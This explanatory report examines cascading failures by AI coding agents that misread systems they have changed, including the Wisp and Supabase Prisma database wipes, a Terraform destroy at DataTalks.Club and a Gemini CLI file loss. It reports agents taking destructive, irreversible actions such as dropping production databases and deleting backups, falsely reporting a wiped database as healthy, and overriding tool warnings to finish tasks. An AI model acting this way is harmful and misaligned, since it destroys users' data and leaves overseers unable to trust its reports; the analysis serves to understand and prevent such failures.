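# Cascading failures when an AI agent misreads a system it has changed

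## How an agent comes to misread a system it has changed

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools, reads the results and chooses its next call. Companies use agents to write code, run servers and maintain databases, and agents doing this work can often delete things. Sometimes an agent deletes, resets or overwrites something and then keeps working from outdated assumptions about the system. Its next step can do more harm than the first. Such a sequence is called a cascading failure, or cascade.

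The underlying problem is older than language models. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on robots and planning programs, under names such as execution monitoring and belief revision, that goes back at least to the early 1990s. That research prescribed how an agent should correct its picture of the world when an action goes wrong. Researchers have to measure what a language model actually does in that situation.

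### The loop and the record

Anthropic's developer documentation describes an agent's work as a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent similarly, with the loop as the core logic that connects the user, the model and the tools. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, such as a shell command or a database query, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the output to what the model reads before writing the next one.

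The agent knows the system only through text. Pakhomov and colleagues call this text the record. It includes the task, the agent's past actions, its reasoning, and the receipts, which are the messages tools return after an action. The world is the actual state of the system, such as database rows and files on disk. The record describes the world, but "nothing enforces that the description is correct". If a thousand rows vanish from a database, the record does not change. The agent finds out only if it runs a query that would show the loss and reads the result correctly.

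Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verifying results as the third phase of the loop, after gathering context and taking action. But verification is another round of tool calls, and its output covers only what the agent thought to check. An agent that edits a program with a script and then runs the tests learns whether they pass, but not that the script also emptied a folder somewhere else.

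Receipts have a similar limit, because they confirm that a tool stored a value but not that the value was correct. Pakhomov and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks. In AgentCE-Bench, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the correct value for each square. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs, and in 393 of those 1,074 (37%) the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps on top of a database, all 72 writes that returned a success message had taken effect. The tools in these tests did what their receipts claimed, but the agent took the receipts to mean more than they did. Neither figure is an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

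### What counts as a cascade

A false belief, in what follows, is a statement about the world on which the agent's words or actions rely and which is not true. The term implies nothing about inner experience. A destructive action is one that removes or overwrites data or infrastructure and that nobody can simply reverse. A sequence is a cascade if it meets three conditions:

- the agent acted on the system;
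- it held a false belief about the result of that action;
- it then took a further harmful action that relied on the false belief.

A later step counts as relying on the agent's false belief if the agent would have had no reason to take it had it known the truth. The first action need not be harmful. When a copy command silently fails, for example, nothing is lost until the agent deletes the original.

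The definition leaves out some serious accidents. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that an agent working for the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production database (the live one that customers use) and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The agent may well have been wrong about what the call would do, but that one call did all the damage, so no later action built on the mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues the ways agents fail on long tasks, gives another example the definition excludes. An agent moving a database drops the backup before the transfer has finished, and the migration then fails with no way to recover. An agent can do that by taking steps in the wrong order, without any false belief about the earlier ones.

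Checking the system again after each action can interrupt a cascade before the most damaging action, but it cannot help when a single call does all the damage.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an agent that makes an unverified assumption at step two and builds each later step on it. The paper adds that the agent usually doesn't record what it didn't know or what it assumed instead. Someone reading along sees a confident next command and no sign of when to object.

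### A database, an empty count and a backup

The following example is hypothetical. Its first step copies real database resets, such as the one in Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* and another in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The deletion of the backups is invented.

A developer asks an agent to check whether an application's database still has the tables and columns that the code expects, and then to tidy up a hosting account that has become expensive. The agent chooses a command that compares the actual layout with the expected one. The command needs a second, disposable database where it can replay past changes, but the agent gives it the address of the live database.

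In tools of this design, the disposable copy "gets wiped at the start of every run, with no prompt", according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for the database-tool company Prisma. Prisma calls this copy the shadow database. Wiping it is right for a real scratch database, but here a command for planning a change erases the application's data. The command then prints the comparison the agent wanted and exits without an error.

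The record now shows an inspection command followed by an ordinary result, but the tables are empty. The agent moves on to the tidying, counts the rows in the main tables, gets zero each time, and concludes that nobody ever used the database. It also finds a month of nightly backups, which the developer pays to store. Reasoning that backups of a database that never held anything are worthless, it deletes them.

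All three conditions hold. The agent acted on the database, believed that its command had changed nothing, and deleted the backups because of that belief. The deletion was reasonable housekeeping given what the agent believed.

### Why the count does not help

It is tempting to blame the agent for jumping to a conclusion, but it did look before it deleted. The trouble is that it looked at something which could not have told it what it needed to know. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. For two competing hypotheses the rule takes a simple form:

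posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other before the observation, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

As an illustration, suppose that before running anything, the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the database has never held data and an 80% chance that it is in use. The agent is also 99% sure that its comparison command only reads. After the command and before the count, the chance that the database held data and the command wiped it is 80% × 1%, or 0.8%.

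| Hypothesis | Before the count | Chance of seeing zero rows | After the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never held data | 20% | 1 | 96% |
| Held data and still does | 79.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Held data until the command wiped it | 0.8% | 1 | 4% |

The count rules out the possibility that the data are still there, but it cannot distinguish between the two remaining hypotheses. An empty database returns zero rows whether it was always empty or became empty a minute ago, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds of "never held data" against "just wiped" therefore stay at 25 to 1 (20% against 0.8% before the count). The probability that the data were still there is divided between these two hypotheses in the same proportion, which raises the agent's confidence that the database never held data from 20% to 96%.

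The 25 to 1 odds came from the agent's mistaken belief about its own command. If the agent had correctly believed that the command was 99% likely to wipe any database it was given, the same zero rows would have left only a 20% chance that the database had always been empty. A better initial guess about the database helps much less. If the agent starts out 95% sure that the database is in use, but still 99% sure that its command only reads, it ends up 84% sure that the database had always been empty.

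As far as anyone can tell from a transcript, language models do not work through this table. But the calculation shows that a flawless reasoner with the same starting assumption would reach the same conclusion. Thinking more carefully about the zero or running the count again would not have helped.

A backup from the night before the command could help the agent tell whether it wiped the database or found it empty. The backup should contain data if the command wiped the database, and nothing if the database was never used. If the chance of finding data is 95% in the first case (backup jobs do fail) and 1% in the second (someone may have mislabelled a file), then finding data favours the wipe by a likelihood ratio of 95 to 1. Combined with prior odds of 25 to 1 against a wipe, this gives odds of 95 to 25 in favour, or a 79% chance that the database held data until the agent ran the command.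 The backup must predate the command, because a nightly job that ran afterwards would have saved an empty database, and opening that file would have strengthened the agent's false belief that the database was never used.

When the agent deletes the backups, it destroys the only remaining copy of the data and the best evidence against its belief that nobody ever used the system. With the database empty and the backups gone, everything a later query can reach is consistent with that belief.

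Being 96% sure was also not enough to justify the deletion. If the data are worth $500,000 to the business, a 4% chance of destroying the last copy is an expected loss of roughly $20,000, while storing the backups costs a few dollars a month. An agent that weighed the stakes would have kept the backups without needing to find out whether they were the last copy.

### Where false beliefs come from

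Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term verification gap for the moment when an agent cannot confirm something it needs to know before its next step. The agent either is acting on a guess about the current state or has already acted and cannot tell whether the action worked. It helps to distinguish four sources of false belief within that gap, because they leave different traces in the record.

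An agent may mistake a failed action for a successful one. Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose shell command fails because it lacks permission. The agent misses the error, although it is in the record, and issues further commands that depend on the change having been made. In another of their examples, an invalid command fails silently, so there is no error to read. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add the case of a change that takes time to appear, where an early check cannot distinguish failure from delay.

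**An agent can mistake a destructive action for a harmless one**, as in the constructed example. This is the nastier case because the output may show nothing wrong. The command in the example did what its makers designed it to do and finished without an error. Misleading names make matters worse. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* says the command behind its own reset "sounds like a read operation". Madden argues that such losses are failures of the tools more than of the agents. He is promoting a new version of Prisma with no shadow database, but he seems at least half right on this point, since a person who misread the same setting would lose the same data.

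**An agent can be wrong about which system its action will reach.** Wang and colleagues describe a web agent that believes it is on one person's profile page while the browser still shows another's, and makes its changes there. With databases, the usual cause is a stored address. Madden cites a request to change one field that ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at production. In the PocketOS case, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, the agent wrote afterwards that it had not checked whether deleting a storage volume by its identifier could reach beyond the environment it meant to change. Repeating a query gives little protection, because the wrong system will keep returning accurate answers about itself. This kind of error overlaps with the previous one, since the comparison command in the constructed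 example is harmless when it points at a scratch database but ruinous when it points at the live one.

**An agent may rely on a belief that was true until one of its own later steps made it false.** Suppose an agent confirms that two folders hold identical files. Twenty steps later, short of disk space, it removes some files from the second folder. Later still, it deletes the first folder as a duplicate, and with it the only remaining copies of those files. The check was correct when the agent ran it, and its output is still in the record, but nothing there marks it as out of date. Other people's changes can have the same effect. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that a developer gave his agent a file describing his whole infrastructure halfway through a clean-up of duplicates, and that the agent's "destroy" command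 then took down everything the file listed, including the live database.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Evidence about such failures is uneven. The firmest account of a single incident rests on the agent's saved transcript and the database's records, which can establish what ran, what the agent wrote before and after, and what the command did, but only for that case. Most incidents become public through the people who lost the data, who know more about the damage than about what led the agent to cause it. Some accounts rely on the agent's own explanation. Fortune (2025), for example, reports that an agent on the coding platform Replit admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries" after it deleted a live database. The model generated that explanation when someone questioned it, and Wisp advises reading the transcript instead, arguing that an agent asked afterwards will construct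 a plausible narrative. Studies of failed runs can count how often agents lose track of a system's state, at least on benchmark tasks and to the extent that the people or models labelling the failures agree. Controlled experiments can show that a false receipt changes what an agent does next, but not how common false receipts are, because the experimenters plant them. Calculations of compounding error can show how quickly small error rates add up over a long task, but only under assumptions about whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

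## An incident reconstructed from the agent's transcript and the database's own records

The database reset in the constructed example copies a real one. Wisp, which sells blogging software, described it in July 2026 after an agent wiped the company's production database. The first sign of trouble was a user who logged back in and received a new account. Nothing looked corrupted, but the database was empty, as if the application had just been installed. Wisp's engineers searched the application logs for a mass deletion, then looked for a faulty script among recent code changes and a scheduled job gone wrong, but found none of these.

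The cause was a single command that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had issued from a team member's machine. The agent took the command to be a read-only check.

### What the command was for

A database's schema defines its tables, the columns in each table and the links between them. Developers change the schema through migrations, which are files of database commands that run in a fixed order. One file might create a table of users, and a later one might add a column for phone numbers. Prisma, the tool Wisp uses, keeps these files in a folder. It also keeps a table in the database, `_prisma_migrations`, that lists which files have already run.

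Prisma checks whether the live database still matches the files by running every file against the shadow database and looking at the resulting layout. It clears the shadow database first because tables left over from a previous run would interfere with the result.

On a developer's own machine, Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database automatically. Prisma's *About the shadow database* says that some cloud providers do not allow this, so the developer has to create a second database and enter its address. The same page warns against using one address for both the real database and the shadow, because that "might delete all the data in your database".

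The agent's command, `migrate diff`, compares two descriptions of a schema. It needs a shadow database only when one of the two is a folder of migrations. Prisma documents comparing such a folder with a production database for cases where someone has fixed something directly on production and needs a migration file to match. So the agent chose a sensible command, and it correctly gave the production address as the database to compare. Its mistake was to give the same address for the shadow database.

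Prisma describes the order of steps for a closely related command, `migrate dev`. If `migrate diff` follows the same order, the agent's command did this:

1. It cleared the shadow database, which was production.
2. It ran the migration files there, creating fresh, empty tables.
3. It read the resulting layout.
4. It compared that layout with the layout of the target database, which was also production.

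By the last step, the command was comparing the rebuilt database with itself, so it almost certainly found no difference. This is an inference, because Wisp does not publish the command's output, but it would explain why the agent saw no cause for alarm. The command would have reported "no difference" whether the database was healthy or had been wiped seconds earlier.

Even an honest "no difference" would have covered only the layout. A table with the right columns and no rows passes a schema comparison.

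### What the agent wrote before and after

Claude Code saves each session to the user's disk as a text file containing the agent's messages and tool calls. Wisp recovered the session file, which shows that the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes" seconds before the command and "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only" immediately afterwards.

The first statement is the more useful evidence. The agent wrote it before there was any damage to explain and before anyone had asked it to account for itself, so it cannot be an excuse. Together the two statements show a false belief in the sense used here, because the agent told its user that nothing had changed when its own command had just erased the application's data. Wisp makes the stronger claim that the agent "genuinely believed" the command was safe, but a transcript cannot settle that.

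The wording also shows that the agent knew it was connecting to production. It called the database "Prod", and the command, as Wisp prints it, gives the address as a variable named `PROD`. The agent was mistaken about the effect of its command.

The agent could connect to the production database because of a leftover settings file. Wisp's engineers searched the project's code for stored database addresses, including in every worktree (an extra working copy of the code on the same machine). In the throwaway worktree where the agent was working, they found a `.env` file, the usual place for passwords and addresses, with owner-level credentials for production. Someone had left it there after an earlier debugging session. Wisp's companion post, published two days earlier, makes the access sound more deliberate. It describes a team that gave the agent production access after seeing it do well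 on a test system, though both accounts can be true.

Wisp says that without the file, the same command would have run against a local database and done no harm. But the agent was trying to check production, so it seems more likely that it would have failed to connect or asked for the address, either of which would have saved the data.

### What the database's records can prove

Wisp started from the database rather than the transcript, and it advises others to do the same, because application logs record what the application tried to do, not what happened to the tables. The `User` table held three rows, all created after the data disappeared. They belonged to returning users whose accounts the login code could not find, so it had created new ones, as it should for new customers.

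Wisp then had to work out how the old rows had disappeared. Postgres, the database system involved, does not record a table's creation time, so Wisp had to infer it from housekeeping data. It relied on four signs in the database and, later, a match between two timestamps.

| What Wisp found | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No `_prisma_migrations` table | Someone deleted rows from the application's tables | Another Prisma command that rebuilds tables without this list |
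| A row estimate of −1 for every important table | Someone deleted rows from tables that Postgres had already measured | The tables never held enough rows for Postgres to measure |
| Almost no deleted rows in the activity counters | A mass deletion, row by row | Nobody ever used the tables, or a crash reset the counters |
| A separate group of tables with months of data intact | Someone dropped the whole database, or the database was new | A script that dropped only the other groups |
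| First new user 72 seconds after the agent's command | The wipe came later than that first new user | The wipe came before the command, and no user had yet noticed |

The second and third signs are weaker than Wisp suggests. Postgres sets a table's row estimate to −1 when the table is created and leaves it there until it first measures the table. By default, it does that automatically only after about fifty rows have changed. A table that has sat unused for three years can therefore show the same −1, and the same near-zero count of deletions, as a table that Prisma dropped and recreated a minute ago. Wisp's engineers knew that their tables had been full, so they could use the two statistics to distinguish dropped tables from emptied ones. An agent without that knowledge, like the one in the constructed example, would learn very little from them.

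The two statistics also don't distinguish a dropped table from one emptied with `TRUNCATE`, a Postgres command that removes all of a table's rows without adding to the count of deleted rows. The missing `_prisma_migrations` table indicates that the tables were dropped, because emptying the application's tables would not have removed it.

The missing list also rules out Wisp's automated deployment system as the cause. That system could run only two Prisma commands. One applies migrations, which would have left a filled-in list, and the other reports their status. Wisp also checked its cloud provider's logs and found no restore or maintenance at the time.

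The surviving tables are the best evidence that the database had once held data. They belonged to separate software that Prisma did not manage, and they contained months of data. Every group of tables that Prisma did manage was empty. Wisp concludes that "only a Prisma CLI command" (a command typed into a terminal) could have left this pattern. That is too strong, because a script could also drop some groups of tables and leave others. But nobody had an obvious reason to write one, and the pattern was a good reason to look for Prisma commands next.

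Wisp needed the transcript to identify the command, because more than one command could have left the database in that state. Prisma's `db push --force-reset`, for instance, also drops the tables and rebuilds them from the project's schema file without writing the list of migrations.

### How well the transcript fits

The developer's machine held nearly 2,000 session files. Wisp searched them for the names of destructive Prisma commands and found one matching file that the agent had last changed during the period in question, in the worktree with the production credentials. The search terms Wisp lists include `migrate reset` and `migrate dev` but not `migrate diff`, so the command that caused the incident would not have matched them. Either some other text in the session must have matched, or Wisp listed a different search from the one it ran. This discrepancy does not cast doubt on Wisp's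 identification of the command, which came from the recorded tool calls.

The transcript records the command at 14:32:39 UTC. The oldest new row in the `User` table dates from 14:33:51, 72 seconds later. Wisp says this match made its reconstruction certain.

The evidence is strong, but it establishes only the latest time the wipe could have happened. The database must have been empty by 14:33:51, when a returning user received a new account. It could already have been empty before 14:32:39 if nobody had logged in. A record of an existing user logging in normally at, say, 14:32:00 would have established an earliest time, but Wisp does not report one. The two times also come from different machines, whose clocks may differ slightly. The case is still convincing because a command that could cause this damage ran against this database about a minute before the first symptom, and Wisp ruled out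 the other explanations it checked.

Readers cannot verify the transcript. Wisp calls it immutable, but it is an ordinary text file that anyone with access to the laptop could edit, and Wisp quotes only fragments. The post gives times of day but omits the date of the incident, the name of the model and how much data the company recovered. Wisp also uses the post to advertise its own product and recommend another company's system for logging what agents do, so it had reasons to tell the story dramatically. However, a company would be unlikely to invent the loss of its own customers' data to sell software, and the technical details are mostly consistent with each other and with Prisma's description of its tool.

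The Wisp case meets two of the three conditions for a cascade, because the agent acted on the system and held a false belief about the result. Wisp documents no further destructive action that relied on that belief. The first command did all the reported damage, and the only harm Wisp mentions from the agent's mistaken verdict is that a user was left to discover the loss. The case is good evidence that an agent can erase a database and report it healthy in the same minute, but it doesn't show how often an agent then goes on to do something worse.

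### The same mistake on Supabase

Less than three weeks after Wisp's post, a second developer reported the same kind of accident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model running in Claude Code, was repairing the schema of a personal project hosted on Supabase, a provider of Postgres databases. It ran `migrate diff` with the production database's address as the shadow database address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

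*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site, is the fullest retelling and follows the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected the agent to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. The losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 configurations for comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether. The migrations folder was out of date and had no instructions for creating them, so Prisma could not rebuild them even as empty tables. The developer later recovered or recreated most of the content from backups and other sources.

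At Wisp the agent declared the database healthy. On Supabase, according to Antipov, the agent sent routine updates for a few minutes, then said it had to stop and check for possible damage. It then told the developer that the database was gone and that the agent itself was to blame. Any false belief it had lasted minutes, and it took no further harmful steps that anyone has reported.

Antipov does not say what prompted the check, but the two missing tables may have contributed. A query on a table that no longer exists returns an error, while a query on an empty table returns zero rows, which looks like an ordinary answer. If so, the outdated folder made the damage worse but also easier to notice.

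There is less evidence for this case than for Wisp's. The AI Incident Database lists three reports, but the other two appear to retell the developer's Reddit post, so there is effectively one witness. One of them dates the accident to early August, after Antipov had already written about it. Nobody has published a full transcript or an examination of the database like Wisp's. The account is credible mainly because it describes a mechanism that Prisma documents and that has affected others.

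One of the others may have been a person working alone. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post by the user azarapersi on the hosting company Railway's support forum, describes typing the same kind of command with the same wrong address. The post does not mention an AI agent. The database had been healthy, with 66 migrations applied, and afterwards it had no tables. The user had no automatic backups, and Railway replied automatically that it could not restore the data. The user understood the cause within minutes and asked for help. People can make this mistake too, so an agent's presence explains less of the first mistake than it might seem. The verdict that followed at Wisp is a separate failure.

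### Prisma's explanation and its changes

Madden, writing for Prisma, attributes most such losses to a few commands that developers built for test databases. Older versions of Prisma made things worse by suggesting `migrate reset`, which erases everything, whenever a database was in a state the tool could not handle. Warnings did not help much with agents. When a warning stops an unattended command, the error message often gives the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task uses it.

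That explanation fits some accidents better than these. Clearing the shadow database never produced a warning, so neither agent had to override one, and firmer warnings would not have helped either of them.

Prisma's earlier changes have the same limitation. Version 6.5 stopped offering to reset the database. Version 6.15 began to require a person's consent for the most destructive commands when it detects an agent running them. On 17 July 2026 Prisma (2026) extended that requirement to `db push` with the option that accepts data loss. These measures cover commands that Prisma recognises as destructive, but `migrate diff` looks like a comparison. A simpler check for whether the two addresses matched would have stopped Wisp's command, in which they were identical, but not azarapersi's, which named production only once.

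According to Prisma, version 7 removed the option to type the shadow database's address into the command and moved the setting to a configuration file. Wisp's agent and the one on Supabase both used the old option, so both were presumably running version 6 or earlier. The change makes it harder to improvise a wrong address during a task, but someone can still put a wrong one in the file, and the version 7 documentation still includes the warning about identical addresses.

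Prisma 8 removes the shadow database altogether. The tool now stores a description of the schema for each version of the project and plans a migration by comparing two of these descriptions, without connecting to any database. There is no address to get wrong. Madden also describes several protections against related accidents:

- The tool has no reset command.
- Each database carries a marker showing which version of the schema it has, and a migration refuses to run if the marker is not the one it expects.
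- Each operation in a migration checks the schema before and after the change.
- A command that would destroy data lists exactly what it would remove, and approval covers only the items on that list.

Removing the shadow is a better answer to the Wisp accident than any warning because it removes the step that erased the data. The other protections mostly concern the schema, so a database with intact tables but missing rows could still pass those checks. Projects on older versions keep the old behaviour until someone upgrades them, and Madden notes that version 8 still lacks some features of version 7. Both agents held database credentials, and Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with such credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

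## Incidents told by the people who watched them

Wisp could check its agent's account against the database. Most people who lose data to an agent publish less thorough reports, which describe what they asked for, what the agent said it was doing, and what was missing afterwards. These reports are fairly good evidence of the order of events and the damage, but they aren't enough to establish how often agents fail or why a model chose one command over another.

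Two of these accounts closely resemble the constructed example. In both, someone asked an agent to tidy up, and the agent appears to have misunderstood what its own earlier step had done. The first account holds up well, but the second has a gap at its most important step.

### How Terraform keeps track of what exists

The first incident involves Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure. A developer writes files that describe a database, the network around it and the servers that use it, and Terraform makes the developer's cloud account match the description. `terraform plan` lists the changes it would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes everything that Terraform manages in that project.

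Terraform records what it manages in a state file, which links each item in the description to a real object in the cloud, such as a particular database. To make a plan, Terraform looks up the objects listed in the state file and compares them with the description. It does not search the account for anything else. If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything in the description from scratch, even if all of it is already running.

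The state file can therefore be wrong about the world without any sign of a problem, just as an agent's record can. Depending on which state file Terraform reads, `terraform destroy` might remove three test servers or a company's whole production system. Unless someone sets up shared storage, the state file is kept in the project's folder on one person's computer.

### DataTalks.Club: a new state file under an old command

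Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes the clean-up of duplicates that Tom's Hardware also reported. The club's course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It ran on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform.

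On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He put them in one Terraform setup anyway, because sharing a private network would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev himself held the first false belief. He had recently changed computers and assumed that the state file was in shared storage, but it was still on the old machine. Claude Code ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. Without the state file, Terraform began to duplicate the existing infrastructure.

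This resembles the mistake in the constructed example, since the agent took an empty list to mean an empty system. Here, though, the output contained a clue, because the plan listed a great many resources to create when the job was only to add one website. Grigorev noticed this, stopped the agent and asked why. The agent answered correctly that Terraform had found no existing resources. So the agent could interpret the list when asked, but it had gone ahead with `apply` without raising the matter.

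Grigorev cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find them with AWS's command-line tool, which queries the account directly, and to delete only those. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Nothing in Grigorev's description of the incident suggests that it picked the wrong ones at this stage.

Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer. He packed it into an archive, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it so that the agent could compare the new resources with the old ones. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file replaced the current one, and Grigorev did not notice.

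Nothing in the cloud changed at that moment. Terraform adds each resource to the state file as it creates it, so the file the agent overwrote should have listed only the duplicates. But the agent replaced it with one that listed the whole course platform.

The agent then had some trouble with the AWS tool and announced that it would use `terraform destroy`. It reasoned that because Terraform had created the resources, "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The reasoning was sound for the state file that had been in the folder a little earlier, because the command would then have removed only the duplicates. But with the file from the archive, the command removed the production database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers.

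The important change was in the Terraform state file on Grigorev's computer. The agent could have seen it by running `terraform state list`, which would have printed the name of everything in that file, including the course platform's database. Checking AWS again before the command would not have helped, because the account still looked as the agent expected.

`terraform destroy` also normally prints what it is about to delete and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes the destructive command as "auto-approve", meaning it ran with an option that skips this confirmation. Terraform still prints the list, but it starts deleting without giving anyone time to read it.

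The incident meets all three conditions for a cascade. The agent replaced the state file, then ran a destructive command on the false belief that Terraform still managed only the duplicates. Like the Wisp agent's promise of read-only checks, the agent's stated reason came before the damage. That reason doesn't show whether the agent misremembered which state file was in place or never considered the question, but the command depended on the same false belief in either case.

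### The backups, and how AWS got them back

The database's automated snapshots were deleted along with it. AWS support told Grigorev that the deletion request had covered everything, which he had not expected. Unlike the agent in the constructed example, this one never found an empty database or made a separate decision about the backups, because a single command removed the database and its backups together. The reports from Wisp and Supabase don't describe such a decision either, so this section has no real case of the full sequence in the constructed example.

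However, Grigorev's search for the backups had the same ambiguity as the row count in that example. He knew that AWS made a snapshot every night at 2 AM, but the console showed none. The database service's event log still had an entry for that morning's backup. Nothing opened when he clicked on it, but the entry proved that a backup had existed. An agent that checked only the list of snapshots could easily have concluded that the database had never had any.

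Around midnight, Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff found a snapshot on their side that his console did not show, and AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The table of students' answers alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had created an empty database to prepare for the restore, and he then had to delete it carefully so as not to confuse it with the recovered one.

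He writes that the incident was his fault because he relied too heavily on the agent to run Terraform commands and on backups he had never fully tested. He says he has since stopped letting agents run those commands. He also reports ignoring advice to use a separate setup for the new website. With a separate setup, the missing state file would not have led Terraform to duplicate the course platform, and he would have had no reason to bring the old file into the clean-up.

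Grigorev judges his own responsibility fairly, but his explanation leaves out how convincing the agent's reason was. He knew the system well, read the reason before the command finished, and found nothing wrong with it. The reason did not cover the state file, so approving the reason did not check what the command would delete.

The account comes from one person, who selected its most important quotation. Still, he teaches data engineering and has little to gain from describing how he lost his students' work, and each step is consistent with how Terraform works.

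### Gemini CLI: a folder that may never have existed

The second case involves Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates it to 21 July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, was comparing the agent with Claude Code. According to Slashdot, he described himself as a curious product manager rather than a developer.

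Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move its files into one called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) recounts what happened next, based on Gupta's own analysis. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename a folder while working inside it, so it proposed to create the new folder and then move the files. The table is based on that account.

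| The agent's step | What it took to be true | What was true, in Gupta's version | What would have shown the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the new folder with `mkdir` | The folder exists | The command failed, so there is no folder | A listing of the place where the folder should be |
| Move the files into it with `move` | The files are in the folder | Each file took the folder's name and replaced the file before it | The same listing, after the first file |
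| Undo the moves at Gupta's request | The files are in the folder and can come back | There is no folder to bring them back from | The failed attempts to retrieve them |

If this version is right, the case is a clear cascade that began with a harmless failure. WinBuzzer repeats Gupta's complaint that the agent never checked whether `mkdir` had worked. The complaint is reasonable whatever happened to the files afterwards. If the agent had looked in the parent folder before moving anything, it would have seen whether the new folder was there.

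### Does Windows behave that way?

Gupta's version depends on the Windows `move` command both moving and renaming files, two uses listed in tldr's reference page *move*. The command puts a file inside the target folder if that folder exists, and otherwise treats the target as a new name for the file. A command meant to put `notes.txt` into a folder called `archive` will instead rename the file `archive` if the folder is missing.

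The related `copy` command has surprised people with similar behaviour. Microsoft's *When you want to copy a file into a folder* describes a customer whose setup script tried to copy a document into a folder it had not yet created. The command created a file with the folder's name instead, and a program that later looked for the folder failed. The customer had expected `copy` to report an error.

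So the renaming is real, but renaming one file does not destroy it. To lose nearly everything, the agent would have had to give many files the same name, one after another, without Windows stopping it. The evidence that this happened is weak.

Gupta's post discusses the command `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, and the two dots for the folder one level up. The built-in help text, reproduced in GeeksforGeeks' *move cmd command*, mentions renaming only for a single file. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter wrote that when several files match, Windows refuses the command and says it cannot move multiple files to a single file. Another insisted that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. The help text is more consistent with the first account. In neither case would the files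 overwrite each other.

The agent could have moved the files one at a time, but then Windows should have asked before replacing the first file with the second. According to Microsoft's documentation for Command Prompt, the older of the two main Windows command lines, `move` asks for confirmation by default unless it runs inside a batch script (a file of saved commands). One commenter suggested that Gemini CLI might run its commands through such a script. In that case Windows would not have asked, but this would not explain how a single command with an asterisk became a series of separate moves.

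In PowerShell, the newer command line, `move` is another name for `Move-Item`, which behaves differently. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, when someone moves several files to a missing folder, the first file takes the folder's name and the next produces an error because a file with that name already exists. The remaining files should therefore survive. The AI Incident Database links to what it describes as the full PowerShell conversation, but this doesn't settle which behaviour applies, because a program started from PowerShell can still send its commands to Command Prompt.

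If Gupta is right that each file replaced the one before it, the last should have survived under the name "anuraag_xyz project". A commenter who examined the agent's output reported that a listing of the desktop showed no such file, and called its absence the "smoking gun" against the explanation. Gupta's analysis, as commenters quote it, mistakenly placed the leftover file in the original folder, but the two dots in the command point one level up. In any case, the agent's final message described the original folder as empty.

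In a passage quoted in the discussion, Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works and that AI had helped him write the explanation. WinBuzzer and the Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* later presented the overwriting as fact. Both appear to rely on Gupta's analysis, so they add little independent support.

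The agent gave a different, more cautious explanation. It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". It added that its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. The new folder was supposed to be outside the project folder, so the agent's search could not have found the files even if the move had worked. The agent still told Gupta that his data was lost. That may have been true, since Gupta looked for the new folder himself and could not find it, but the agent's failed search was not evidence of it.

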